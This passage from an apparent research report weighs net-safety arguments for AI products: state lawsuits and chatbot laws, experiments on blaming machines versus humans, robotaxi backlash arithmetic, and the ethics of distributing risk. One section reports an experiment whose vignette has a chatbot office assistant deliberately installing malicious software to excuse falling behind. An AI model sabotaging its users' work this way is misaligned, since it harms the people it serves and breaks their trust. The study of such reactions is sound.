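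After the Raines sued, 45 state attorneys general warned OpenAI to protect young users, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Texas's attorney general had already begun investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more states sued it on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

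*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states sued separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence and suicide, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

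OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were better than those of many competitors, and cited parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it had introduced in August. It also said that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That resembles the start of a net-safety argument, but OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes.

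### New laws on companions and AI therapy

Several states have passed laws without waiting for the lawsuits.

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI. Companies that document their testing gain a legal defense. |
| Nevada | 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide mental-health care. |
| Illinois | 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it. |
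| New York | 2025 | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thinking by referring users to crisis services, and must remind users that they are not human. |
| California | 2026 | Similar rules for companions, plus break reminders for minors, annual reports from 2027 and a right for injured users to sue. |

The California and New York laws regulate how companion chatbots behave but do not require evidence that the chatbots help anyone. California's annual reports will include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services. This would be useful but, like OpenAI's compliance score, it measures how chatbots respond rather than what happens to users.

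Utah's law comes closest to requiring a comparison. To qualify for the legal defense, a company must test its chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional. A chatbot could fail this test and still be the safest help available to someone who could not see a therapist.

Illinois bans chatbots from offering therapy on their own, and the ban would apply even if a large trial had shown that a chatbot prevented suicides. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The evidence so far gives Illinois good reason to be cautious, but the law has no exception for a product later shown to work, so it could keep people from a treatment that would have helped them.

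### Whether authorities rejected a net-safety case

Except in Illinois, authorities have mostly had no evidence of net benefit to reject, because companies have not given them any. NEDA had a trial of Tessa, but it tested another version, on different people. OpenAI has published useful evidence that ChatGPT's replies have improved, but this does not show that users are better off. OpenAI has not had to prove to the FDA that ChatGPT works as a treatment, because it sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not yet authorized any.

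The state lawsuits rely mainly on consumer-protection law, under which a company can lose for exaggerating a product's safety even if the product helps more people than it harms. As with Cruise, the complaint is partly about the product and partly about what the company said about it.

Private lawsuits could make OpenAI justify ChatGPT's design. Under one of California's tests for defective design, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts have yet to settle how far such rules apply to chatbots. If they do apply, OpenAI would need evidence of how ChatGPT affects its users. A comparison with having no chatbot would not be enough, because the test also considers whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI would have to explain why it could not have offered a version of ChatGPT that kept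 the benefits and did less harm.

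## Experiments on how people judge machine failures

CDC's advisers gave up RotaShield partly because they feared that parents would lose confidence in other vaccines, and Kalra warned that one crash could halt the robotaxi industry. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested similar predictions about public reactions, mostly with vignettes, short invented stories in which either a person or a machine causes the same harm. In most of these experiments, people demand more safety from machines than from humans and blame machines more for the same accident. But the gap is often modest, and some studies found no gap or the opposite one.

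### How safe people say a driverless car must be

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent measured how much risk people would accept from ordinary and self-driving cars. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls in China and South Korea, and 1,048 gave usable answers. About half were asked about ordinary cars and the rest about self-driving ones, so nobody had to compare the two. Each person saw a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, and rated how acceptable each was.

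The researchers then plotted, for each group, how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose, and compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept. Half of the Koreans, for example, accepted about ten deaths a year per million people from human driving, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. On average across several such comparisons, participants implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human driving in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 and 2.4. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes corresponds to a ratio of about 5.6, which would satisfy the typical participant on injuries, but its record is still too short to show whether it would do so on deaths.

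People tolerate more risk in practice than they say they would in surveys. South Korea's road death rate was 85 per million, more than eight times what half of the Koreans said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans kept driving. Both groups probably understated what they would tolerate, so the ratio between the limits for human-driven and self-driving cars may be more reliable than either limit. That ratio would still be too high if people understate their tolerance more for an unfamiliar technology.

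Distrust seems to explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, and told them the ride was as safe as one with an average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and their lower trust explained this better than fear did. Some may not have believed this safety claim.

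In three studies of 4,566 Americans, Shariff and colleagues investigated why people demand so much of self-driving cars. They suspected that the causes were algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person) and people's inflated views of their own driving. In the first study, the median respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars.

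The third study tested whether correcting these inflated views would lower the demands. In May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. These participants then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, while the others ranked themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars barely differed from the others', so overconfidence may be correlated with those demands without causing them.

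On average, participants in that study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. Shariff and colleagues call the public's demands extreme and potentially unrealistic. That description fits this study less well than the first, in which few people would ride in a car that was slightly safer than average. By definition, about one in five human drivers already meets the standard that participants in this study set for self-driving cars.

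### Blame for the same crash

Juries and judges could make robotaxis more expensive to operate if they treat machines more harshly than people. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports experiments on 967 trial judges, nearly all American, at judicial conferences. In the first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking woman as she glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors, depending on the version. The text stated that self-driving and ordinary cars had similar accident rates.

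Judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the self-driving taxi, compared with 43 percent to the taxi with a human driver. The woman could recover money only if the taxi bore at least half of the fault, and 67 percent of judges assigned it that much in the self-driving version, compared with 51 percent in the human version. Judges were more likely to assign at least half of the fault to a driver called Bonnie (60 percent) than to one called Brad (43 percent).

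The other 436 judges read that the taxi company was fully liable and only had to set an award for pain and suffering. They gave an average of $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the averages differed because of unusually high and low awards. For instance, 13 percent of judges awarded nothing for the human driver's crash, compared with 6 percent for the self-driving car's. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure.

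The damages result is better evidence of bias than the fault result, though it is statistically messier. A judge could reasonably blame the company more than a dazzled driver because the company should have tested its sensors against glare. But the woman's injury and the company that had to pay were the same in both versions, so there was less reason for the damages to differ.

The bias also depends on the kind of accident. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 British participants six traffic incidents. In five, participants blamed the automated system more than an experienced human driver, but in the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human much more. A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the danger. People may therefore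 judge each kind of driver by what they think it is good at, instead of holding machines to a higher standard in everything.

Zhang and colleagues also criticize an earlier experiment in which participants blamed automation more than human drivers. Its scenarios attributed the crash to a "malfunction" when the machine was driving but to "inattentiveness" when a person was, so participants may have reacted to the wording. This objection does not apply to Rachlinski and Wistrich, who used the same glare in both versions.

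### Crashes that the automated car did not cause

Other drivers cause many robotaxi crashes, including the three known fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. People sometimes blame the automated car for these crashes anyway. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused the crash. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those who used the automated system blamed that system.

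*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* offers the explanation that, after such a crash, people notice that the occupant was not in control and imagine that a human driver would have prevented it. They then hold the car's maker more liable than they would a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. People who distrust automated cars are more likely to reason this way. Sometimes they will be wrong about what a human driver could have prevented. For example, a human driver probably could not have avoided the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian.

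In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided the blame for crashes involving a vehicle and a pedestrian. When the vehicle was fully automated, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. A regulator who expects this blame has a selfish reason to suspend a robotaxi company after a bad crash, even if its cars are safer than human drivers.

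### Experiments in which machines got less blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies of how people assign blame when a car kills a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, while a second driver monitored the first and could intervene. If only one of them made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether it was a person or a machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

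The size of this effect varied a lot. On a 100-point scale, the human driver received about 17 points more blame than the machine in each of the first two studies, but only 2.6 points more in the last, in which a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic news articles. The last study probably gives the best estimate of public opinion, and it suggests that people split the blame almost evenly.

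Awad and colleagues worry that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, because juries that blame drivers will put too little pressure on manufacturers. They point to the Herzberg case, where the press focused on the distracted safety driver and a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. But Arizona's governor still suspended Uber's testing, which shows that a company can lose its permission to operate even when it escapes most of the blame for a death.

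In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) examined cases in which a person and a machine, acting independently, both contributed to the same harm. Across three studies, 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was the machine.

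These results may be compatible with the judges' bias against self-driving taxis. Meier and colleagues specified who had violated a norm, while Rachlinski and Wistrich left judges to decide how much fault lay in being fooled by glare. Prejudice about machines may matter more when fault is unclear. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and 628 people across three studies might be too few to reveal a small bias.

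### Whether one failure damages trust in other systems

A backlash would do the most harm if the failure of one company's product turned people against all similar products. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested for this effect with a story about an office assistant who deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a person for others. In a control version, the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

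| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behavior | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The first two rows come from a study of 720 people. One assistant's sabotage lowered their opinion of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The last two rows come from a second study, of 684 people, in which the assistant was named Ezal. Sabotage by an AI lowered these participants' opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human did not lower their opinion of humanity.

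Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard. A more innocent explanation is that people have met thousands of other humans and have much less experience with AI, so they learn more about AI from one bad example. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general as less likely than humans to act immorally. The story also involved deliberate wrongdoing, whereas most failures that lead to recalls are errors.

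Manoli and colleagues summarize 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on ordinary mistakes in government welfare programs. When an algorithm made a wrong decision, people lost more confidence in other algorithms doing similar work than they lost in other officials after a human mistake. Losing confidence in other copies of the same software would be reasonable, because they may share a flaw, but there is less reason to lose confidence in software from another developer.

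### Why one accident can have such large effects

In his influential paper *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat some accidents as signals of what may happen next. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause a great deal if it suggests that worse ones will follow. Slovic's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. In his surveys, people judged an accident to be a stronger warning when they dreaded the risk involved and thought it was poorly understood.

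A year later, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) described how such a signal spreads. Journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people pass on news of an accident, and each can make it seem more or less serious. Their reactions then lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules for related products, among other effects. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much attention as Herzberg's. The theory describes this case well in hindsight but is too flexible to predict which accident will set off a backlash.

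Ritov and Baron demonstrated omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill ten in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Any vaccine that killed fewer than ten in 10,000 would lower a child's risk. Many participants still demanded a safer vaccine, and the most deaths they would accept averaged about five in 10,000. Connolly and Reb (2003) found little sign of the bias when they changed the questions, so its strength in real decisions about vaccines is uncertain.

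Betrayal aversion is a particular dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe the original experiments, by Koehler and Gershoff (2003). Participants awarded more punitive damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. They accepted almost double the total risk to avoid the small chance that the vaccine would harm them.

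Omission bias could explain the vaccine choice equally well, since the second vaccine can harm people directly. But it cannot explain the smoke alarm result, because the refrigerator also caused a fire. Shariff and colleagues infer that companies may worsen the reaction to a crash by promising that self-driving cars will save lives, and suggest emphasizing convenience instead. Their inference is plausible, but none of their three studies tested it.

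### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measured reactions to imaginary cases, often among people who had never seen a driverless car. But in a 2025 survey by the market-research company J.D. Power, about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in self-driving technology, compared with about one-fifth of those who had not. Some of that difference must come from nervous people avoiding robotaxis, so the gap exaggerates how much a ride changes people's minds.

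San Francisco provides better evidence because pollsters asked voters in general. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for robotaxis in the city rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025. The Cruise crash happened between the two polls and ended that company's service, but opinion of robotaxis still improved as Waymo expanded. This fits the vaccine evidence from 1999 and 2021, when doubts about one vaccine did not clearly spread to others.

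National opinion is less favorable. According to Shariff and colleagues, surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, after the deaths involving Uber and Tesla cars. AAA's 2025 survey found that about 61 percent of drivers were afraid and 13 percent would trust a self-driving car. Fear had fallen back to about its late-2017 level, but not much below it, despite seven more years of development.

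Waymo's half a million rides a week in 2026 are consistent with these surveys, because a taxi company can fill its cars even if most people refuse to use them. Stated attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to whether robotaxis can find customers. They may be a better guide to political support, because people who would never ride in a robotaxi still vote and share the road with them.

### How large a backlash would cancel the lives saved

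A simple calculation shows when fear of a backlash is a good reason to wait. In the earlier arithmetic on RAND's model, slightly safer cars in limited use save about 185 lives a year, and much safer cars in wide use save about 26,600. Suppose a country can launch the slightly safer cars now or wait five years for something better. Launching now saves about 925 lives over those five years, which is about as many as the much safer cars would later save in 13 days.

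Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether launching now brings the much safer cars into wide use sooner. A backlash does the reverse and postpones them. Each year gained or lost is worth about 26,600 lives, so the two options are equal when:

chance of a backlash = (years gained by launching early + 0.035) ÷ years of delay from a backlash

The table shows the chance of a backlash above which waiting saves more lives.

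| Years gained by launching early | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| One | 52% | 21% | 5% |
| Five | Never | Never | 25% |

These thresholds apply to the extra chance of a backlash from launching early. Waiting does not remove the risk of a backlash, because cars that are 90 percent safer and cover 80 percent of miles would still be involved in about 3,000 deaths a year, any of which could become notorious. Most of the thresholds are lower than the 47 percent from RAND's scenarios, mainly because RAND's alternative was to wait until 2040, which gives an early launch much more time to save lives.

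Experience with robotaxis so far suggests that a backlash causes only short delays. Uber resumed limited testing nine months after Herzberg's death, and Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix that same month. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, but Waymo continued to grow. If a backlash delays the whole industry by less than a year, launching early is worthwhile whenever it brings much safer cars forward by a year. If launching early doesn't bring those cars forward, even a 5 percent chance of a nine-month delay is enough to cancel the benefit.

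Nuclear power is a warning against assuming that delays will be short. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Three Mile Island was only part of the reason, since rising costs had reduced orders before the accident. But if a robotaxi crash led to a 34-year delay, and launching early gained only one year, a 3 percent chance of that crash would be enough to justify waiting.

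## When an overall safety figure is enough, and when it is not

A backlash can be a reason to delay a safer product even if the people objecting are wrong. Surveys cannot settle whether they are wrong, because that is partly a moral question. Philosophers and safety engineers have raised four serious objections to the net-safety argument: one failure may show that the safety figure is mistaken, a lower total may leave some people worse off, a good average may not excuse a careless act, and bystanders never agreed to the risk. Any of these can defeat the argument, but more often they are reasons to repair the product, disclose its faults or compensate the people it injures.

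### The case for following the total

The best reason to rely on an overall safety figure is that statistical victims are real people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region that expects 400 road deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. Chance largely evens out over so many crashes, so about 100 more people will actually die each year if belts stay optional. Nobody will know which 100, but each loses as much as a victim named in the newspapers.

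Hansson also describes three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer so rare that doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the number of leukemia cases from ten to 15, so researchers can detect the increase but cannot tell which five cases the chemical caused. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks like chance. A regulator who acted only on the first chemical would protect people according to how easily the victims can be identified.

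A regulator who keeps a safer car off the road also harms people, because pedestrians stay exposed to more dangerous human drivers. Anyone who makes that decision should be able to explain it to the families of the people the car would have saved. A 5 percent cut in American road deaths would save nearly 2,000 people a year, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that even a small reduction is a powerful moral reason to promote automated cars. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would greatly reduce risk.

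### What one failure reveals about every copy

After a human driver causes a crash, there is little reason to think that other drivers are more dangerous than they seemed. A robotaxi crash is different because the same software drives the whole fleet, so a fault in one car is probably a common flaw. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much one crash should change an estimate:

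odds of a flaw after the crash = odds before × (chance of this record with the flaw ÷ chance without it)

Suppose a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars has one serious crash per 100 million miles if its software is sound, which is roughly Waymo's rate so far. If the cars share a serious software flaw, the fleet has 100 serious crashes over the same distance, or one every million miles. Human drivers have about 21 per 100 million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. Before launch, engineers put the chance of such a flaw at 1 percent. The table shows what they should believe after the fleet's first serious crash, depending on how far it had driven.

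| Miles before the first serious crash | Chance of a flaw | Expected serious crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 27% | 28 |
| 2 million | 12% | 13 |
| 5 million | 0.7% | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 1.0 |

Before launch, the expected rate was about two serious crashes per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the human rate. A single crash after the first million miles raises the expected rate to 28, which is higher than the human rate, and a regulator would be right to suspend the fleet.

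The crash counts heavily against the fleet because it is 100 times as likely with the flaw as without it. But a flawed fleet would probably have crashed sooner, so each crash-free mile before the crash counts in the fleet's favor. The two effects cancel if the first crash happens at about 4.7 million miles. If it happens later, the chance of a flaw is below the original 1 percent. For someone who instead started with a 10 percent chance of a flaw, a first crash at any point in the first 3.8 million miles would make the fleet look more dangerous than human drivers.

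A long record is good evidence against a flaw that causes frequent crashes, but not against one that appears only in rare situations. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian almost certainly had such a flaw, and the fleet's earlier miles, up to five million of them, were almost no evidence against it. But a fleet with a known flaw can still be safer than human drivers. Cruise estimated that this flaw would add one to ten serious crashes per 100 million miles. If the rest of its driving had been as safe as Waymo's, the fleet would still have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who have 21 per 100 million miles, so the flaw justified repairing the cars but not abandoning them.

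Miles already driven also become less useful as evidence when the software changes. Koopman speculated in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (January 2026) that a major software change explained why Waymo's cars had begun to pass stopped school buses. If an update changes how the cars drive, the relevant distance in the table is the distance driven since the update. Waymo's record since then largely resolves this concern for ordinary city driving, but it is weaker evidence about school buses, which the cars meet far less often.

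Failed repairs are also evidence about a company's engineering process. By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars, despite a software fix and a recall. Education Week (2026) reports nine more in Atlanta. Koopman concludes that outsiders should no longer take Waymo's word that a problem is fixed. Suppose a good engineering process fixes a problem nine times in ten, a poor one fixes it four times in ten, and there is a 10 percent chance that a company's process is poor. After two failed repairs, that chance rises to 80 percent, and the chance that the next repair will work falls from 85 to 50 percent. This estimate is too harsh if the problem is unusually hard, because even a good process might then fail twice. Still, the calculation supports the California DMV's demand for proof before Waymo returns to freeways, where an earlier correction had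 also failed. In Austin, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after the recall, as Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

This arithmetic assumes that crashes happen independently. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes events that could cause many robotaxis to fail at once, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights, an overloaded phone network, or a faulty update that causes several severe crashes before the company can reverse it. Human drivers rarely fail together. A few years of safe driving are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a decade, so a company also needs to test its cars under such conditions and try each update on a few cars first.

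### Who bears the remaining risk

The philosopher Patrick Lin raises a worry that would remain even if the safety figures were perfect. If automated cars halved road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that a liberal state must not sacrifice some people's right to life for the benefit of others, but they deny that allowing the cars would do this. In their view, the decision should be judged by each person's risk at the time it is made. Someone who flies because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen well, even if the plane crashes. Likewise, if automated cars lower everyone's risk, allowing them was in the interest of the 4,000 too. They accept that the worry applies if the cars raise the risk for some identifiable group.

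In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) gives this reply a theoretical basis. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to everyone it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so they hold that no number of mild headaches outweighs a death. They disagree about whether a complaint about risk depends on a person's chance of harm or on the harm that follows.

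*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a million children will all die of a virus unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First | All survive, each with one paralyzed leg | 0 |
| Second | Each has a 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 1,000 |
| Third | 1,000 known children die, and the rest stay healthy | 1,000 |

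Anyone who only counts deaths must treat the second and third vaccines as equally good. Frick instead judges each vaccine by the prospects it gives each child beforehand. If a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0, then the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to every child. That is more than the first, so a doctor could honestly tell each family that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child. The doctor could not honestly say this about the third vaccine to the families of the 1,000.

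Other contractualists judge by who turns out to be harmed, and they prefer the first vaccine. The second vaccine will almost certainly fail to save at least one child, whose complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralyzed leg. Applied consistently, this method would forbid almost any activity that carries a small risk of death for the sake of a lesser benefit, including driving to work. Fried (2015) makes a broader form of this criticism in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

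Prospects are the better guide for most safety decisions, but they depend on what people know, and Rüger shows that this can lead to strange results. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass or at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass. The hostage in the ordinary box would die if he shot at it. The hostages in the heavy boxes would survive but be disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that one should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's method then favors letting Zeta die, although the only change is that nobody can see her.

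A company should not benefit from failing to find out who is at risk. Frick would let a doctor give a vaccine without first identifying the children it will not protect, if the test is very expensive. But such information is often easy to get. The CDC already had the data that later suggested RotaShield was riskier for older infants, and a robotaxi company usually knows whether its car hit a passenger, a cyclist or a child. A company that claims to lower everyone's risk should therefore publish separate figures for the groups it can reasonably distinguish.

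Hansson reaches a similar view from a different starting point. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that good reasons can override it. He would allow a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for instance, accept the danger from one another's cars in return for being able to drive. He thinks requiring only a greater total benefit is too lenient, because it would allow a factory to endanger its neighbors for profits that go elsewhere. Requiring every risky act to benefit each person it exposes would be too strict, because it would forbid a stranger's drive to work, which does nothing for the pedestrians along the way.

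Protecting individuals in this way can lead to more deaths. In one of Hansson's cases, a factory has a gas leak, and the only available repairman has a 90 percent chance of dying if the manager sends him in. The manager could release the gas instead, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about ten would die. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman. Judging by prospects supports Hansson's view, because no neighbor's risk comes close to the repairman's. His view loses that support if we judge by results, because at least one neighbor will almost certainly die, and that death is as bad as the repairman's. Fairness to the repairman is a strong reason not to send him, but it is hard to believe it would still be enough if the gas killed 1,000 people.

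Robotaxis raise the same issue on a larger scale. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept automated cars that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The table uses invented totals to compare such cars with others that save just as many lives.

| Deaths per year | No automated cars | Lower risk for everyone | Risk transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
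| Car occupants | 10,000 | 9,250 | 9,000 |
| Pedestrians | 2,000 | 1,850 | 2,100 |
| Total | 12,000 | 11,100 | 11,100 |

The cars in the last column lower occupants' risk by 10 percent and raise pedestrians' risk by 5 percent. Most people both ride and walk, and they would still gain unless their risk on foot was more than twice their risk in a car. But people who walk a lot and seldom ride, including many who cannot afford a car, would be worse off, so a regulator should insist that the company make its cars safer for pedestrians. Waymo's record in cities looks more like the middle column, since its cars injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do.

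Knowing who the victims are is not enough to prove that risk has been transferred to them. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but only kill children getting on or off school buses. That would be an appalling transfer if few such children had died before, but if more of them had died before, the cars would have made those children safer too. Similarly, Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is a good reason to investigate, but the Tenderloin also has unusually many emergency calls, which would lead to more incidents there even if the cars drove equally well everywhere.

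Companies have a commercial reason to favor passengers, who pay for the rides. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms will obey an ethical restriction that reduces their profits. Engineers can also shift risk by accident. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), most methods for planning a car's movements measure risk only from the car's own perspective, or assume that everyone nearby faces the same risk. Risk generally differs from person to person, so a car could lower the risk it measures while raising a cyclist's.

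Risk can also shift from future road users to present ones. RAND's early-launch scenario avoids this because its cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers from the start. Someone who judged only by total harm might accept cars that were worse than human drivers at first, if wide use made them improve sooner. Koopman and Widen object that this endangers people now for benefits that may never arrive. Their objection is strong, especially since a company can keep human drivers behind the wheel until its software improves.

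### Careless acts by safe drivers

Courts do not excuse a careless act because the person has a good record. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is still guilty. Koopman and Widen would judge software by the same standard and hold the manufacturer responsible.

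This objection can apply even if nobody's risk has gone up. In another of their examples, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The company is still tolerating a danger it could easily remove. Tesla once programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and recalled them in 2022. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA has not historically considered a vehicle's net safety in recall decisions.

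The main reply is that punishing an act is different from withdrawing permission to drive. A person who runs a red light may have to pay a fine and compensate a victim, but usually keeps their license. The comparison with human drivers therefore supports fines and damages for a first offense, and a ban only if the offenses continue. In Austin, about 98 percent of drivers who received a school-bus violation in one semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars share software, so the company is more like one driver with 24 violations than 24 drivers with one each.

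Koopman also compares those 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 percent, with a rate of about 1 percent for human drivers. This exaggerates the difference, because a Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly five times as far as a typical private car. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's cars still broke the rule more than twice as often as human drivers.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, but Waymo refused, citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. A simple calculation supports Waymo more than Koopman allows. If 200 cars do a quarter of their driving in those hours, they cover about 900,000 miles in an 18-week semester. Over that distance, human drivers would have about three more injury crashes than Waymo would at its fleet-wide rates, with 0.18 of them serious. Stopping would therefore reduce serious injuries only if each illegal pass had at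 least a 1-in-130 chance of seriously injuring a child. At that rate, the district's 7,000 recorded violations would have seriously injured more than 50 children, and there is no sign that they did.

But Waymo had better options than driving as usual or stopping altogether. Koopman points out that the district has an app that tracks its buses and that school districts publish their bus stops. Waymo could have kept its cars away from the buses, or used human drivers near them, and preserved most of the safety benefit. Continuing as before exposed children to a danger the company could have avoided, and Koopman writes that "it is not their gamble to make".

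Koopman's standard requires a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in every specific situation. Taken literally, this is too strict. Software can't get drunk or fall asleep, so it could prevent thousands of deaths even if it occasionally made a mistake that no careful driver would make. The standard is more reasonable for clear-cut situations that a company can identify in advance and remove from the operating domain. Koopman applies it this way to school buses.

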